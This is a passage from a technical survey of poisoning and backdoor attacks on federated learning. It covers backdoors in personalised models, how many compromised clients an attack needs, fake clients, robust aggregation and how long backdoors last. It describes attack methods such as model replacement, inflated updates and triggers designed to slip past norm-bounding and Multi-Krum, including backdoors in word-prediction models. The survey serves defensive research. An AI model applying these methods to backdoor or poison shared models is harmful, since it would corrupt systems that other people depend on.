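In one experiment, 60 clients trained a model to sort articles into 14 categories. Fifteen of them had articles from the target category, which made up 60% of their data. The attacker watched for 30 rounds and then blocked five clients. By round 200, accuracy on the target category was 6%, compared with 53% without the attack and 53% to 54% when the attacker blocked five clients at random. The paper's introduction reports a fall from 87% to 17% for five blocked clients, but those figures don't appear in the results section. The attack worked less well on handwritten digits, where blocking five clients lowered accuracy on the target digit only from 80% to 78%.

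Overall accuracy fell by an average of just 1% in the experiments with encrypted traffic, partly because losing 47 points on one of 14 equally common categories takes only 3.4 points off the average. Severi and colleagues report results by class, not by client, but the formula above gives a rough estimate for each client. If the 15 clients with the target category see it as often in use as in training, each loses about 0.6 × 47 = 28 points, while the other 45 lose almost nothing.

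Attackers can combine poisoning with blocking updates, which isn't strictly poisoning because nobody sends a false update. In a test on digits with unencrypted traffic and a limit on the size of updates, accuracy on the target digit was 80% without an attack. It fell to 59% when the attacker blocked seven clients, to 66% when seven malicious clients poisoned the model, and to 40% with both.

The proposed defence treats unusual clients in the opposite way to Krum. The server uses the attacker's own method to identify the clients that contribute most to a class, then selects them more often. According to the introduction, this raised accuracy on the target category to 96%, higher than before the attack. But the server needs examples of the class, so it has to know in advance which group to protect.

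Even accuracy figures for each client can leave out some of the harm. *EAB-FL* (2024) describes a poisoning attack that lowers accuracy for a chosen group of people, such as one race or gender, while keeping it high for others, and reports that overall accuracy stays relatively good. Members of such a group may be spread over many clients, so a model could look accurate for a hospital's patients overall and still be wrong for many of those in the group.

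Trying to treat clients more equally can give malicious clients more influence. *FairMean* (2026), which studies clients with deliberately mislabelled data, notes that the server can promote fairness by giving more weight to honest clients with a high loss. But wrong labels also tend to cause a high loss, and the server doesn't know which clients are honest.

### When every input has the trigger

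Clients can differ in how badly a backdoor affects them even if all their inputs contain the trigger, because local training gives them somewhat different models. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on individual clients in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*. One of their datasets, FEMNIST, consists of handwritten characters from 3,400 clients.

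The compromised clients pool their data and train a backdoored model X. Whenever the server selects a compromised client, that client sends an update that points from the current global model towards X. The malicious updates therefore all point towards X, while updates from honest clients with different data point in many directions and partly cancel out. The trigger is a slight warping of the image, which the researchers applied to all test images.

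They then ranked the honest clients by the sum of their accuracy on ordinary images and the attack's success rate, which is the share of images with the trigger that get the attacker's label. The table also shows how similar each group's mix of classes was to the attackers' (1 means the same proportions).

| Honest clients | Similarity to attackers' data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98% |
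| Next 24% | 0.91 | 67% |
| Next 25% | 0.90 | 58% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.85 | 32% |

The average is about 47%, which poorly describes a client in the top 1% or the bottom half. Lai and colleagues attribute the pattern to data similarity, because a client whose data resemble the attackers' sends updates that point in similar directions, which helps the backdoor take hold.

The ranking exaggerates the contrast because it sorts clients partly by how well the attack worked on them. The similarity figures are better evidence because they were not used in the ranking. The printed formula for the success rate also counts images that already belonged to the attacker's target class. If 40% of a client's images are in that class, the success rate could be 40% even if the attack had no effect. This could explain some of the differences between clients.

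Averages can also make a defence look better than it is. When attackers controlled 0.5% of clients, various server defences lowered the attack's average success rate, but it was still 86% among the worst-hit quarter of honest clients.

### Three ways to personalise a model

Personalised federated learning deliberately gives clients different models. This gives some protection against evasion. It might also stop a backdoor from spreading, but that depends on how clients personalise the model, as the toy classifier with a backdoor shows. Its parameters are (1, −1, −10), and the third coordinate of an input is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not.

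In the simplest approach, fine-tuning, each client continues training the whole global model on its own data. As in joint training, data without the trigger never change the third parameter, so it stays at −10 however long the client trains.

In a method called Ditto, each client trains a personal model alongside its copy of the global model. The personal model wₖ minimises

ℓ(wₖ) + λ · ‖wₖ − w‖

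where ℓ(wₖ) is the loss on the client's own data and w is the global model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the global model, and λ sets its strength. If λ is 0, the client trains alone.

In the toy model, a small λ delays the harm to the client but doesn't prevent it. The client's loss doesn't depend on the third parameter, so only the penalty changes that parameter. For any λ above 0, the penalty is smallest when the parameter equals the global model's −10. A smaller λ only makes the parameter approach that value more slowly.

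Clients can also keep some layers private. In FedRep, they share the layers that extract features from an input, but each has its own final layer, which turns the features into a label. Suppose the shared layers in a toy version extract two features, x₁ − x₂ and whether the trigger is present. The attacker's final layer gives the trigger feature a weight of −10. An honest client's training data never contains the trigger, so its weight for that feature stays at the starting value, say 0. The input (3, 2) with the trigger then scores 1 − 10 = −9 on the attacker's model but 1 on the honest client's, which still gives the right answer.

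### Which forms resist backdoors?

*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared six personalised methods in 600 experiments on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. One malicious client took part in every tenth round and could only poison its own data. It used four kinds of trigger, including a small grid of pixels and a faint Hello Kitty image blended into the whole picture.

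The results largely match the toy model. Fine-tuning, Ditto and FedEM, which all share the whole model, gave little or no protection. With a large network on CIFAR-10, the blended trigger worked 97.5% of the time with FedAvg and 95.6% with Ditto. A smaller λ lowered the trigger's success rate with Ditto only slightly and slowed training considerably. Fifty passes of fine-tuning over each client's data left the success rate unchanged.

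FedRep, in which clients keep their own final layers, held the success rate below 20% for the blended trigger and below 10% for the others. A plot of the features showed that its shared layers had learned to recognise the triggers, so the protection came from those final layers. FedBN, in which clients keep their own batch-normalisation layers (which rescale values inside the network), also resisted well when clients had different data. When their data were similar, FedBN no longer protected the larger network, probably because the clients' private layers became too alike.

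Qin and colleagues used this to defend ordinary FedAvg. After training, each client resets the final layer to random values and retrains only that layer on its own data. The blended trigger's success rate fell from 97.5% to 47.2% on the larger network and from 76.7% to 13.8% on a smaller one, while ordinary accuracy rose slightly. Retraining the final layer without resetting it first had almost no effect. The toy model suggests a reason, since its weight of −10 stays in place unless the client deletes it.

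### Attacks that survive personalisation

Later attackers designed triggers that a client's own layers would respond to. *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first examines why older backdoors fail. With methods that share the whole model, the backdoors worked about 90% of the time on the global model and usually 60% to 80% on the personal ones. Removing the penalty that ties the two together reduced success on the personal models to 10%. With FedBN and FedRep, the backdoor was dormant in the shared layers. Briefly training the private layers on images with the trigger brought the success rate back to nearly 100%, whereas the same training on models without a backdoor left it at around 10%.

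The Bad-PFL attack uses features of the target class as its trigger. If the target is "truck", the trigger makes an image look slightly more like a truck to the model, and a second distortion hides the features of the image's true class. Any client with trucks in its data trains its private layers to respond to truck features.

The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them compromised. The older figure is the highest of six attacks.

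| Training | Best older attack | Bad-PFL |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 97% | 99.9% |
| Ditto | 79% | 94% |
| FedBN | 59% | 82% |
| FedRep | 28% | 98% |

Sharing final layers seems to remove most of FedRep's advantage. FedPAC gives each client a final layer that is a weighted mix of several clients' layers, and one of the older attacks succeeded against it 82% of the time.

Bad-PFL also survived further local training. After 45 extra steps, its success rate with FedRep was still 97%.

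It is less clear how much of this success requires poisoning. The distortion that hides the true class is a one-step evasion attack, and the truck-like features work much like a targeted evasion attack. Each can change a pixel value by up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, so together they can change it by up to 8, a common limit in evasion experiments. Fan and colleagues tested what happens without either part of the trigger and found that the truck-like features matter most. Separating the effects of evasion and poisoning would require testing the complete trigger on an unpoisoned model. The attacker also has to compute a new trigger for each image and add it to the victim's input, so this attack lacks poisoning's usual advantage of reaching victims through the server.

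Other attacks also threaten personalised models. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) targets methods with private layers, and its attack remained a threat even with the best of six defences. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) adjusts the trigger so that learning the backdoor is compatible with learning the ordinary task. According to its abstract, defended personalised systems may offer a "false sense of security". *DCInject* (2026) hides its trigger in an image's frequencies instead of in a visible patch, and reports success against several personalised methods.

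Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Qin's attacker took part once every ten rounds, while Fan's ten compromised clients supplied an average of one malicious update per round. Dao and colleagues found many such differences between backdoor studies, as well as programming errors. For example, most attacks added the trigger after the software had normalised the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before.

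Both Qin and Fan also report only averages over clients, so their results do not show which clients the backdoors affect most. Lai's results suggest it may be those whose data resemble the attackers'.

### Scrambled labels

Personalisation alone did not protect clients from a simple untargeted attack. Kim and colleagues had 10 of 40 clients scramble the labels of their CIFAR-10 training data. Their graph shows that accuracy on ordinary images fell with both FedAvg and the personalised FedEM, but held up better with the adversarially trained versions, FAT and pFedDef; they give no exact figures. FAT gives all clients the same model, so the benefit seems to come from adversarial training rather than personalisation. Kim and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps by exposing models to more abnormal data.

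They also warn that FedEM and pFedDef may be vulnerable to clients that send very large, random updates. Existing defences against such updates may not work because the server has to average several shared components instead of one model.

### Can personalisation rescue a badly corrupted model?

Whether private, personalised final layers can help clients recover from poisoned shared layers depends on what the attacker has done to the features. Suppose the shared layers of a toy model extract one feature, z = x₁ − x₂, and each client's final layer multiplies it by its own weight v. If the attacker reverses the feature to x₂ − x₁, clients can recover by changing v from 1 to −1, which ordinary local training would do. But if the attacker makes the feature 0 for every input, the score is 0 whatever v is, so no final layer can tell the classes apart.

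The closest evidence comes from Lai and colleagues, whose attack pulls the global model towards a backdoored model over many rounds. On FEMNIST, older attacks struggled against FedDC, a personalisation method, but the new attack had an average success rate of about 91%. The researchers think the clients' models ended up so close to the backdoored one that local training could not pull them away. Even the most promising combination of personalisation and defence left more than 60% of honest clients compromised. The shared features still worked on ordinary images in these experiments, so the results do not show what happens when an attacker destroys those features.

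A client can abandon the shared model and train alone, but its accuracy may drop a lot. In Kim's experiments without poisoning, clients that trained alone did far worse than FedAvg clients on CIFAR-10 but better on fake news. A client with plenty of suitable data may therefore lose little by leaving a poisoned federation, while one that depends on other clients' data has no good alternative.

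## How many clients must an attacker control to poison a deployed system?

Many of the experiments described so far gave the attacker 10% to 30% of the clients. That is easy in a simulation with ten or 100 clients, but Gboard has about a billion installations. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the leading untargeted attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. Some defences were designed for attackers who control 50%. Most later work on the question responds to this paper.

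Shejwalkar and colleagues consider much smaller shares realistic. They put the limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone. For Gboard, that would still be a million phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning. The limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, since nobody has counted compromised phones. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

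Their main argument for the lower limit is cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their protections, so 100,000 would cost $2.5 million before other expenses. Renting phones that criminals have already infected, or hiding malicious code in a popular app, might be cheaper. In either case the attacker must get past Android's checks for malware and tampering, and needs engineers to keep the malicious code working as the keyboard app changes. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or faking clicks on adverts. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit share of clients, but could probably control the server too.

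### What plain averaging withstood

Earlier papers had argued that a single malicious client could stop plain averaging from producing a useful model. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this with 34,000 simulated clients on FEMNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and 5,000 on Purchase, a set of shopping records. The server selected 25 or 50 clients per round.

The data poisoners trained on a large amount of mislabelled data. On FEMNIST, each had 20,000 examples, while an honest client had about 20. The model poisoners trained in reverse to make the model worse, then multiplied the update by a very large number. The table shows the global model's accuracy.

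| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in large federations, because the server rarely selects a compromised client.

The figures for data poisoning support this reasonably well, but those for model poisoning are shaky. The table follows the paper's introduction, but the results section reports that model poisoning lowered FEMNIST accuracy by about two points and data poisoning by about five. It is also unclear what the CIFAR-10 and Purchase experiments simulated, because 0.01% of CIFAR-10's 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client and 0.01% of Purchase's 5,000 is half a client.

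A bigger problem is that the paper reports the best accuracy the model reached in any round. According to the paper, a model poisoner stops all further learning under plain averaging as soon as the server selects it. On FEMNIST, 0.01% is three or four clients, and with 50 clients per round the server selects one of them in about 0.5% of rounds. Over 500 rounds, there is about a 90% chance that this happens at least once, and the first time comes after roughly 200 rounds on average. The 73.4% may therefore be the model's accuracy shortly before the attack ruined it. That is still a fair measure if the company keeps earlier versions and releases the best one, because users would then get a model that stopped improving too early, which is much less harmful than a broken one.

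### How often the server selects a compromised client

If a share M of the clients is compromised and the server picks n clients at random from a large federation, the probability that it picks at least one compromised client is

1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

The table applies this to several cases, assuming that all clients have equal weight. (The last row is exact for a federation of only 100 clients, where the formula is slightly off.)

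| Compromised clients | Clients per round | Rounds with at least one compromised client | Weight of one client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 39% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 99% | 0.02% |
| 10 of 100 | 10 | 67% | 10% |

The protection that Shejwalkar and colleagues found therefore depends heavily on their small rounds. They report that production systems can select up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, an attacker with 0.01% of the clients would take part in 39% of rounds. If the server accepted updates of any size, the attacker would probably ruin the model within the first few rounds. Larger rounds reduce each client's weight, but the attacker can compensate by inflating the update, as in model replacement.

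Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that random selection makes attacks harder than most papers assume. In their example, the server selects ten of 100 clients per round. They put the probability of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible.

That figure is the probability that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker with several clients can use whichever one the server picks. With ten compromised clients, at least one takes part in 67% of rounds, and the probability that this happens in five given consecutive rounds is 0.67⁵, or about 13%. Over hundreds of rounds of training, such a streak is almost certain to occur, and the first one finishes after about 20 rounds on average.

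Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. This is about right, but few attacks need four. Controlling 36 clients would give a 99% chance of getting at least one in, and an attacker who accepts that many rounds will pass without an attack can manage with far fewer.

### Limiting what one client can do

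Robust aggregation makes inflated updates much less effective. In its simplest form, norm-bounding, the server sets a maximum length τ. If an update Δ is longer than that, the server replaces it with

Δ · τ / ‖Δ‖

and then averages as usual. The update is now shorter but still points in the same direction, so a malicious client keeps some influence.

Suppose the server applies this rule, with a maximum length of 1, to the ten clients with the toy classifier w = (1, −1). Client 1 again tries to reverse every label by sending (−20, 20), which succeeded in one round under plain averaging. The server now shortens the update to about (−0.71, 0.71), and averaging reduces it to (−0.07, 0.07). The labels flip when the parameters pass zero, which takes 15 rounds if the honest clients send no change. Normally the honest clients would push the parameters back, and they cancel the attack if each of the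 nine sends (0.08, −0.08).

Another rule, the trimmed mean, treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values, removes the m highest and the m lowest, and averages the rest, where m is the expected number of malicious clients. Suppose three honest clients send a change of 0.1 for a parameter, three send 0.2 and three send 0.3, while the attacker sends −20. With m = 1, the server removes the −20 and one of the 0.3s. The remaining eight average 0.19, close to the honest clients' average of 0.2. The median is similar but keeps only the middle value.

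Multi-Krum compares whole updates. It picks the update closest to its neighbours, as Krum does, then repeats this with the remaining updates and averages the picked ones. With ten clients and one expected attacker, it can keep at most five updates. It would exclude an update of (−20, 20) for being too far from the others, but it would also exclude the updates of at least four of the nine honest clients in that round.

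Multi-Krum also takes a lot of computation. With 5,000 clients per round, the server would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, and each update may contain millions of numbers. Norm-bounding requires only the length of each update. The trimmed mean, the median and Multi-Krum all require the clients' individual values, which standard secure aggregation hides from the server.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm-bounding, which requires little computation, was good enough. With norm-bounding, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, and up to 1% of clients compromised, their attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. When 0.1% of clients carried out model poisoning for 5,000 rounds, accuracy was unaffected under trimmed mean and Multi-Krum and fell by less than five points under norm-bounding. In theory, trimmed mean should tolerate up to 25% malicious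 clients, but on FEMNIST it did worse than norm-bounding with only 10%.

They also recommend limiting how much data each client may use. According to the paper, data poisoning had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 even when each compromised client had 1,000 times as much data as an average honest one. This doesn't quite fit the earlier results, in which clients with about that much data lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by at least two points.

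With norm-bounding, the number of clients per round matters much less. On average, compromised clients make up a share M of each round, so together they can move the global model by about M·τ per round at most, whether the server selects 50 clients or 5,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that round size made no noticeable difference, except for model poisoning under plain averaging.

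### Backdoors need fewer clients

All of these results are for untargeted poisoning, which has to overcome the honest clients' training on ordinary inputs. That training may do little to counter a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although label flipping meant to lower general accuracy hardly affects even an undefended model. Under plain averaging, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoor worked half the time with only 0.01% of clients compromised, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

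The toy classifier shows how a backdoor can get past norm-bounding. To install one, client 1 has to lower the third parameter, the trigger's weight, which honest clients leave unchanged. With ten clients and each update limited to length 1, the parameter falls by 0.1 per round, and after 11 rounds the classifier mislabels the input (3, 2) whenever the trigger is present.

In a large federation the same attack takes longer. If 0.1% of clients are compromised, the parameter falls by an average of 0.001 per round, and the attack needs about 1,000 rounds. With 0.01% it needs about 10,000. Federated training on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, so an attacker with 0.1% of clients would often have enough time, but one with 0.01% would succeed only in the longest runs, if at all. Norm-bounding can therefore slow the attack without stopping it, although these numbers depend on the chosen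 maximum length, and in a real neural network honest training would probably interfere with the backdoor to some extent.

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks with 100 clients, from which the server randomly selected ten each round. The attacker controlled between one and ten clients, which could not take part more often than honest ones. In the more realistic of two settings, clients had different mixes of data, slower devices trained less, and some clients lost their connection before sending an update. The researchers averaged each attack's success rate over the last 10% of rounds and measured how much it fluctuated, since a backdoor that works in the final round may have failed shortly before.

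In the idealised setting, several attacks succeeded nearly every time on many of the datasets, but results varied much more in the realistic setting. On Texas hospital records, backdoors for rare inputs stayed effective, but model replacement and two other attacks did much worse. On shopping records, an attack that splits the trigger among several clients often succeeded at one share of compromised clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, so an operator would have noticed. Controlling more clients did not always make an attack more successful. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, news articles and film reviews.

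Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to random selection, but their description of the setup suggests that the server selected clients at random in both settings. If so, the cause must be the mixed data and devices. The experiments are also weak evidence about Gboard and are probably more relevant to small federations. With only 100 clients, even a single compromised one is 1% of the federation, which is 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest for model poisoning, and it has a tenth of the weight in any round that includes it.

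These tests used no defence, which may be realistic. Chen and colleagues looked at 14 platforms for building or simulating federated systems and found that only three offered a defence against poisoning.

### Federations of hospitals or banks

In a federation of organisations, all clients usually take part in every round, so random selection gives no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied data poisoning by the people whose records the organisations hold, such as a bank's customers. In one of their examples, 50 organisations have 50 malicious customers between them, either one at each organisation or all at the same one. Neither arrangement had a noticeable effect, even under plain averaging. When the malicious customers are spread out, the honest customers at each organisation outweigh them, and when they are all at one organisation, the other 49 organisations outweigh it.

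The researchers did not test model poisoning in this setting, because they consider it unrealistic. An outsider would have to break into a professionally run computer system and stay there throughout training, or a member would have to break its contract and risk prosecution.

This argument about motives and security may hold for a large consortium whose members have much to lose, but it does not show that the model would withstand an attack. In a federation of five equally weighted hospitals, a single dishonest employee with access to one hospital's training software could replace the model by multiplying an update by five, if the server accepted the result. Data poisoning can also work when there are few clients, as when one client in ten taught a shared language model to refuse requests about a chosen topic.

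### Fake clients are cheaper

If an app doesn't check who joins the federation, an attacker can run many fake clients on one computer, each posing as a separate user, without breaking into anyone's device. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compared the cost and effect of fake clients with those of real users' devices that an attacker has hijacked.

If an attacker can rent an infected device, such as a security camera or a router, for $1, and one in 100 such devices runs the targeted app, a hijacked client would cost $100, because the attacker has to rent 100 devices to find one. A fake client would cost only $1, because any device will do.

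Fake clients have no real data, so the attacker can't easily tell what an honest update looks like. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore hijacked a few real clients and trained an image generator on their photos. The fake clients then used the generated photos to work out how much a malicious update could differ from an honest one before the server would reject it.

The table shows the drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy from each attack, in percentage points. The federation had 1,000 clients before the attack, the server selected 25 per round, and about 10% of all clients were malicious.

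| Aggregation | Accuracy without attack | 112 fake ($112) | 1 hijacked, 110 fake ($111) | 5 hijacked, 106 fake ($500) | 100 hijacked ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76% | 27 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Norm-bounding | 79% | 26 | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| Trimmed mean | 84% | 40 | 54 | 56 | 56 |
| Multi-Krum | 83% | 1 | 35 | 48 | 49 |

Multi-Krum almost completely stopped the fake clients when they had no real data, but a single hijacked client was enough to make them dangerous. With five hijacked clients, an attacker who spent $500 did nearly as much damage as one who spent $10,000. The attacker needed the image generator to do this much damage. When the fake clients instead reused the photos from the five hijacked clients, Multi-Krum lost only 6.5 points, because the fake clients' updates were too similar for the attacker to judge what the server would accept.

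The real losses could be even larger, because Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were given the exact number of malicious clients in each round. But CIFAR-10 seems easy to attack. On FEMNIST, the median lost only 2.5 points with the same share of fake clients.

The experiments also show that norm-bounding weakens as the model converges, because honest updates get shorter while malicious ones can stay at the maximum length. In one 2,000-round test, malicious updates influenced the model more than honest ones after round 1,500. A lower maximum limits the attacker but also slows honest learning. When the researchers raised the maximum from 0.5 to 2, accuracy without an attack improved from 79% to 84%, but the accuracy lost to 100 hijacked clients doubled from 37 to 74 points.

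The dollar figures are rough, and they don't apply to a system like Gboard. To make up 10% of a federation with a billion genuine phones, an attacker would need about 111 million fake ones, and the operator would probably notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave fake clients out for this reason, arguing that a company that lets in millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning. But $112 would hardly stop someone from attacking a small app with 1,000 users and no checks on who joins.

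### The dispute over realistic numbers

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) reject the view that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. In their attack, each compromised client works without communicating with the others. It trains honestly, then shifts its update in a harmful direction. To avoid standing out, it keeps the shift similar in size to the global model's changes in past rounds. The attacker doesn't need to know which aggregation rule the server uses.

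When 20% of clients were malicious, the attack reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by 81 percentage points under plain averaging, 15 under the trimmed mean and 12.5 under Multi-Krum. Several newer defences failed when only 5% of clients were malicious. In a test with 50,000 clients, with 500 participating in each round, the attack again did more damage than competing attacks against nearly every defence.

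These results don't contradict those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because even the smallest share that Mouri and colleagues tested, 1%, is 100 times the earlier paper's limit for model poisoning. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could infect many phones, each of which would then poison the model without further instructions. The attacker wouldn't have to coordinate the phones, but the malware would still have to break into each one and tamper with its training software. They cite known malware to show that such hidden tampering is possible, but these examples don't show that an attacker could reach a fifth of an app's users, which would be 200,000 phones in a federation of a million.

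FLTrust worked best of the defences. In it, the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives little weight to client updates that point in a different direction from its own. Mouri and colleagues recommend it where such data is available, but note that federated learning is meant to spare the server from holding clients' data. The dataset also has to be representative. When they skewed its mix of classes on the shopping records, accuracy fell from 74% to 62%.

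A smaller share of malicious clients might be enough if honest updates differ widely. Some servers don't wait for slow clients and combine whatever updates have arrived after a certain time. The clients then start from different versions of the global model, so their updates vary more and a malicious one is easier to hide. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on such systems that got past three common types of defence, which look for updates that differ from the rest, models that perform badly, and models that are unsure of their predictions.

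Researchers still often test defences against attackers who control a large share of the clients. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* uses nine malicious clients out of 25 (36%), and all clients have similar data. Such tests help compare defences under stress, but they don't show how likely an attack on a phone keyboard is to succeed. A federation of a few organisations could conceivably face an attack on that scale.

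### Has anyone poisoned a deployed system?

Confirmed cases of poisoning in deployed systems are hard to find. Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues promise examples from healthcare, finance and autonomous vehicles in *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, but their abstract names no attacked system. WithSecure's *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* describes an attack that the researchers carried out themselves to demonstrate the danger. Their target was a model that learns from data on many machines to detect unusual behaviour on computers.

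The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are difficult and rarely worth the effort, because a successful attack, especially a backdoor, could easily go unnoticed. Even untargeted poisoning may be hard to recognise if the damage is small. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a company whose model could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% because of an attack. The company has never seen the better model, so it may assume this is the best it can do.

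## How long does the damage last, and can it be undone?

An evasion attack does not change the model's parameters, so the damage stops when the distorted inputs stop arriving. But the weakness remains, and the attacker can exploit it again with another input until someone changes the model.

Poison stays in the model after the attacker has left. Updates from honest clients may gradually remove it, but if they don't, someone has to repair the model. The repair helps only clients that install the new version. Suppose the server replaces the backdoored toy classifier, (1, −1, −10), with the clean one, (1, −1, 0). A phone that has been offline for a month still has the old copy and gives the wrong answer when the trigger appears.

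### Why honest training may not remove a backdoor

Honest training corrects only behaviour that affects the loss on honest clients' data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, estimated how the change that an attack makes to the global model develops in later rounds. For a single parameter, with one training step per round, their formula simplifies to

δₜ₊₁ = (1 − η·h) · δₜ

Here δₜ is how far the attack has shifted the parameter in round t, and η is the learning rate. The curvature h measures how quickly the gradient of the honest clients' average loss changes as the parameter moves.

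If η·h is 0.1, the shift shrinks by a tenth each round, and less than half is left after seven rounds. If only one client in ten has data that involve this parameter, η·h falls to 0.01 and halving the shift takes 69 rounds. If no client has such data, h is 0 and the shift never shrinks, as with the toy classifier's third parameter.

Sun and colleagues tested this on pictures of clothes, with ten attacks at different points in training. After the first attack, the product of the curvature and the shift was 3.56, and the effect soon faded. After the other nine, the product was between 0 and 0.07, as the theory predicts for attacks with lasting effects.

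Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) give a similar explanation in *Neurotoxin*. Honest clients' updates mostly change a small share of the parameters, so they tend to erase backdoors that rely on those parameters but may not erase those that rely on other parameters.

### How many rounds backdoors survive

Researchers often measure a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds its success rate stays above 50% after the attacker leaves. Zhang and colleagues measured it in a word-prediction model with 8,000 clients. The attacker controlled one client in each round of the attack, and the server limited the size of updates. The backdoor made the model use an insult to complete a common phrase about people. The table compares a standard attack with Neurotoxin, which is designed to conflict less with honest clients' updates.

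| Rounds with an attack | Clients per round | Lifespan, standard attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 17 | 70 |
| 80 | 10 | 78 | 123 |
| 150 | 100 | 56 | 154 |

In another test, the standard attack's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24, while Neurotoxin's stayed above zero for more than 170. When the researchers shortened the 80-round attack's trigger to a single common word, the standard attack's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 32, probably because honest clients often use that word.

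Dao and colleagues point out that the Neurotoxin study trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, which may exaggerate the backdoor's success. In their benchmark, BackFed, Neurotoxin's effectiveness depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset.

BackFed compromised 10% of clients, ran each attack for 300 rounds on a model that had already converged, and then trained for 300 rounds without an attacker. The table shows the results under FedAvg, with success rates averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

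| Trigger | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: success | FEMNIST: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58% | 263 | 65% | 48 |
| Pattern split among clients | 38% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare inputs | 47% | 0 | 92% | 198 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 97% | 299 | 60% | 40 |
| Trigger from a generator network (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 98% | 299 |

A lifespan of 299 means that the backdoor outlasted the test. A lifespan of 0 means that the backdoor was already below 50% when the attack ended, not that it faded quickly. Dao and colleagues conclude that backdoors for rare inputs generally last longer than fixed patterns, but only the FEMNIST results clearly support this.

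A3FL and IBA have long lifespans on CIFAR-10 partly because their optimised triggers also work as evasion attacks. Triggers of this kind fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. Removing the poison would not stop this part of the attack.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the server's learning rate, which sets how far each round moves the global model. At a high rate, a backdoor takes hold faster, but honest updates also erase it faster. Dao and colleagues recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

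Backdoors in their two language models hardly faded. After 200 rounds of model replacement, the success rate stayed above 95% for another 200 rounds with no attacker present. One of the triggers was "pasta from Astoria tastes", which few honest clients would type. The attackers also controlled far more clients than those in Zhang's experiments.

These lifespans are measured in training rounds, so a backdoor stops fading when training stops. One with a lifespan of 70 rounds would probably do little harm if honest clients trained for another 1,000 rounds before the model's release. If the company released the model after 20 rounds, every installed copy would keep the backdoor until the next version.

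Sun and colleagues studied attacks that target particular images, with attackers making up half the clients in each round they attacked. When the attack targeted a single image, the model was still more than 50% confident in the wrong label ten rounds after the attack, even when the server used the median or trimmed mean. With ten targeted images, the effect usually faded within five to nine rounds.

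In the proposed remedy, honest clients add random noise to parameters that their own training barely changes. This removed the effect within one round when clients had similar data and within five rounds when they did not. Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. The remedy might not work on the toy classifier, since random noise is as likely to lower the third parameter as to raise it.

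It is unclear whether the effects of poisoning fade faster when clients' data differ. In Sun's experiments, attacks lasted longer when the data differed. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, found that they faded sooner, and suggest that more varied updates overwrite more of the poison. The two teams used different attacks, which may explain the disagreement.

### Going back to an earlier model, or starting again

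The simplest repair is to return to a global model from before the attack. The server doesn't have to identify the malicious clients, but it must have kept earlier versions and know when the attack began. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the server usually doesn't know this, because detection methods need several updates to flag a client confidently. By then the model may have been poisoned for many rounds, and going back too far discards honest clients' contributions.

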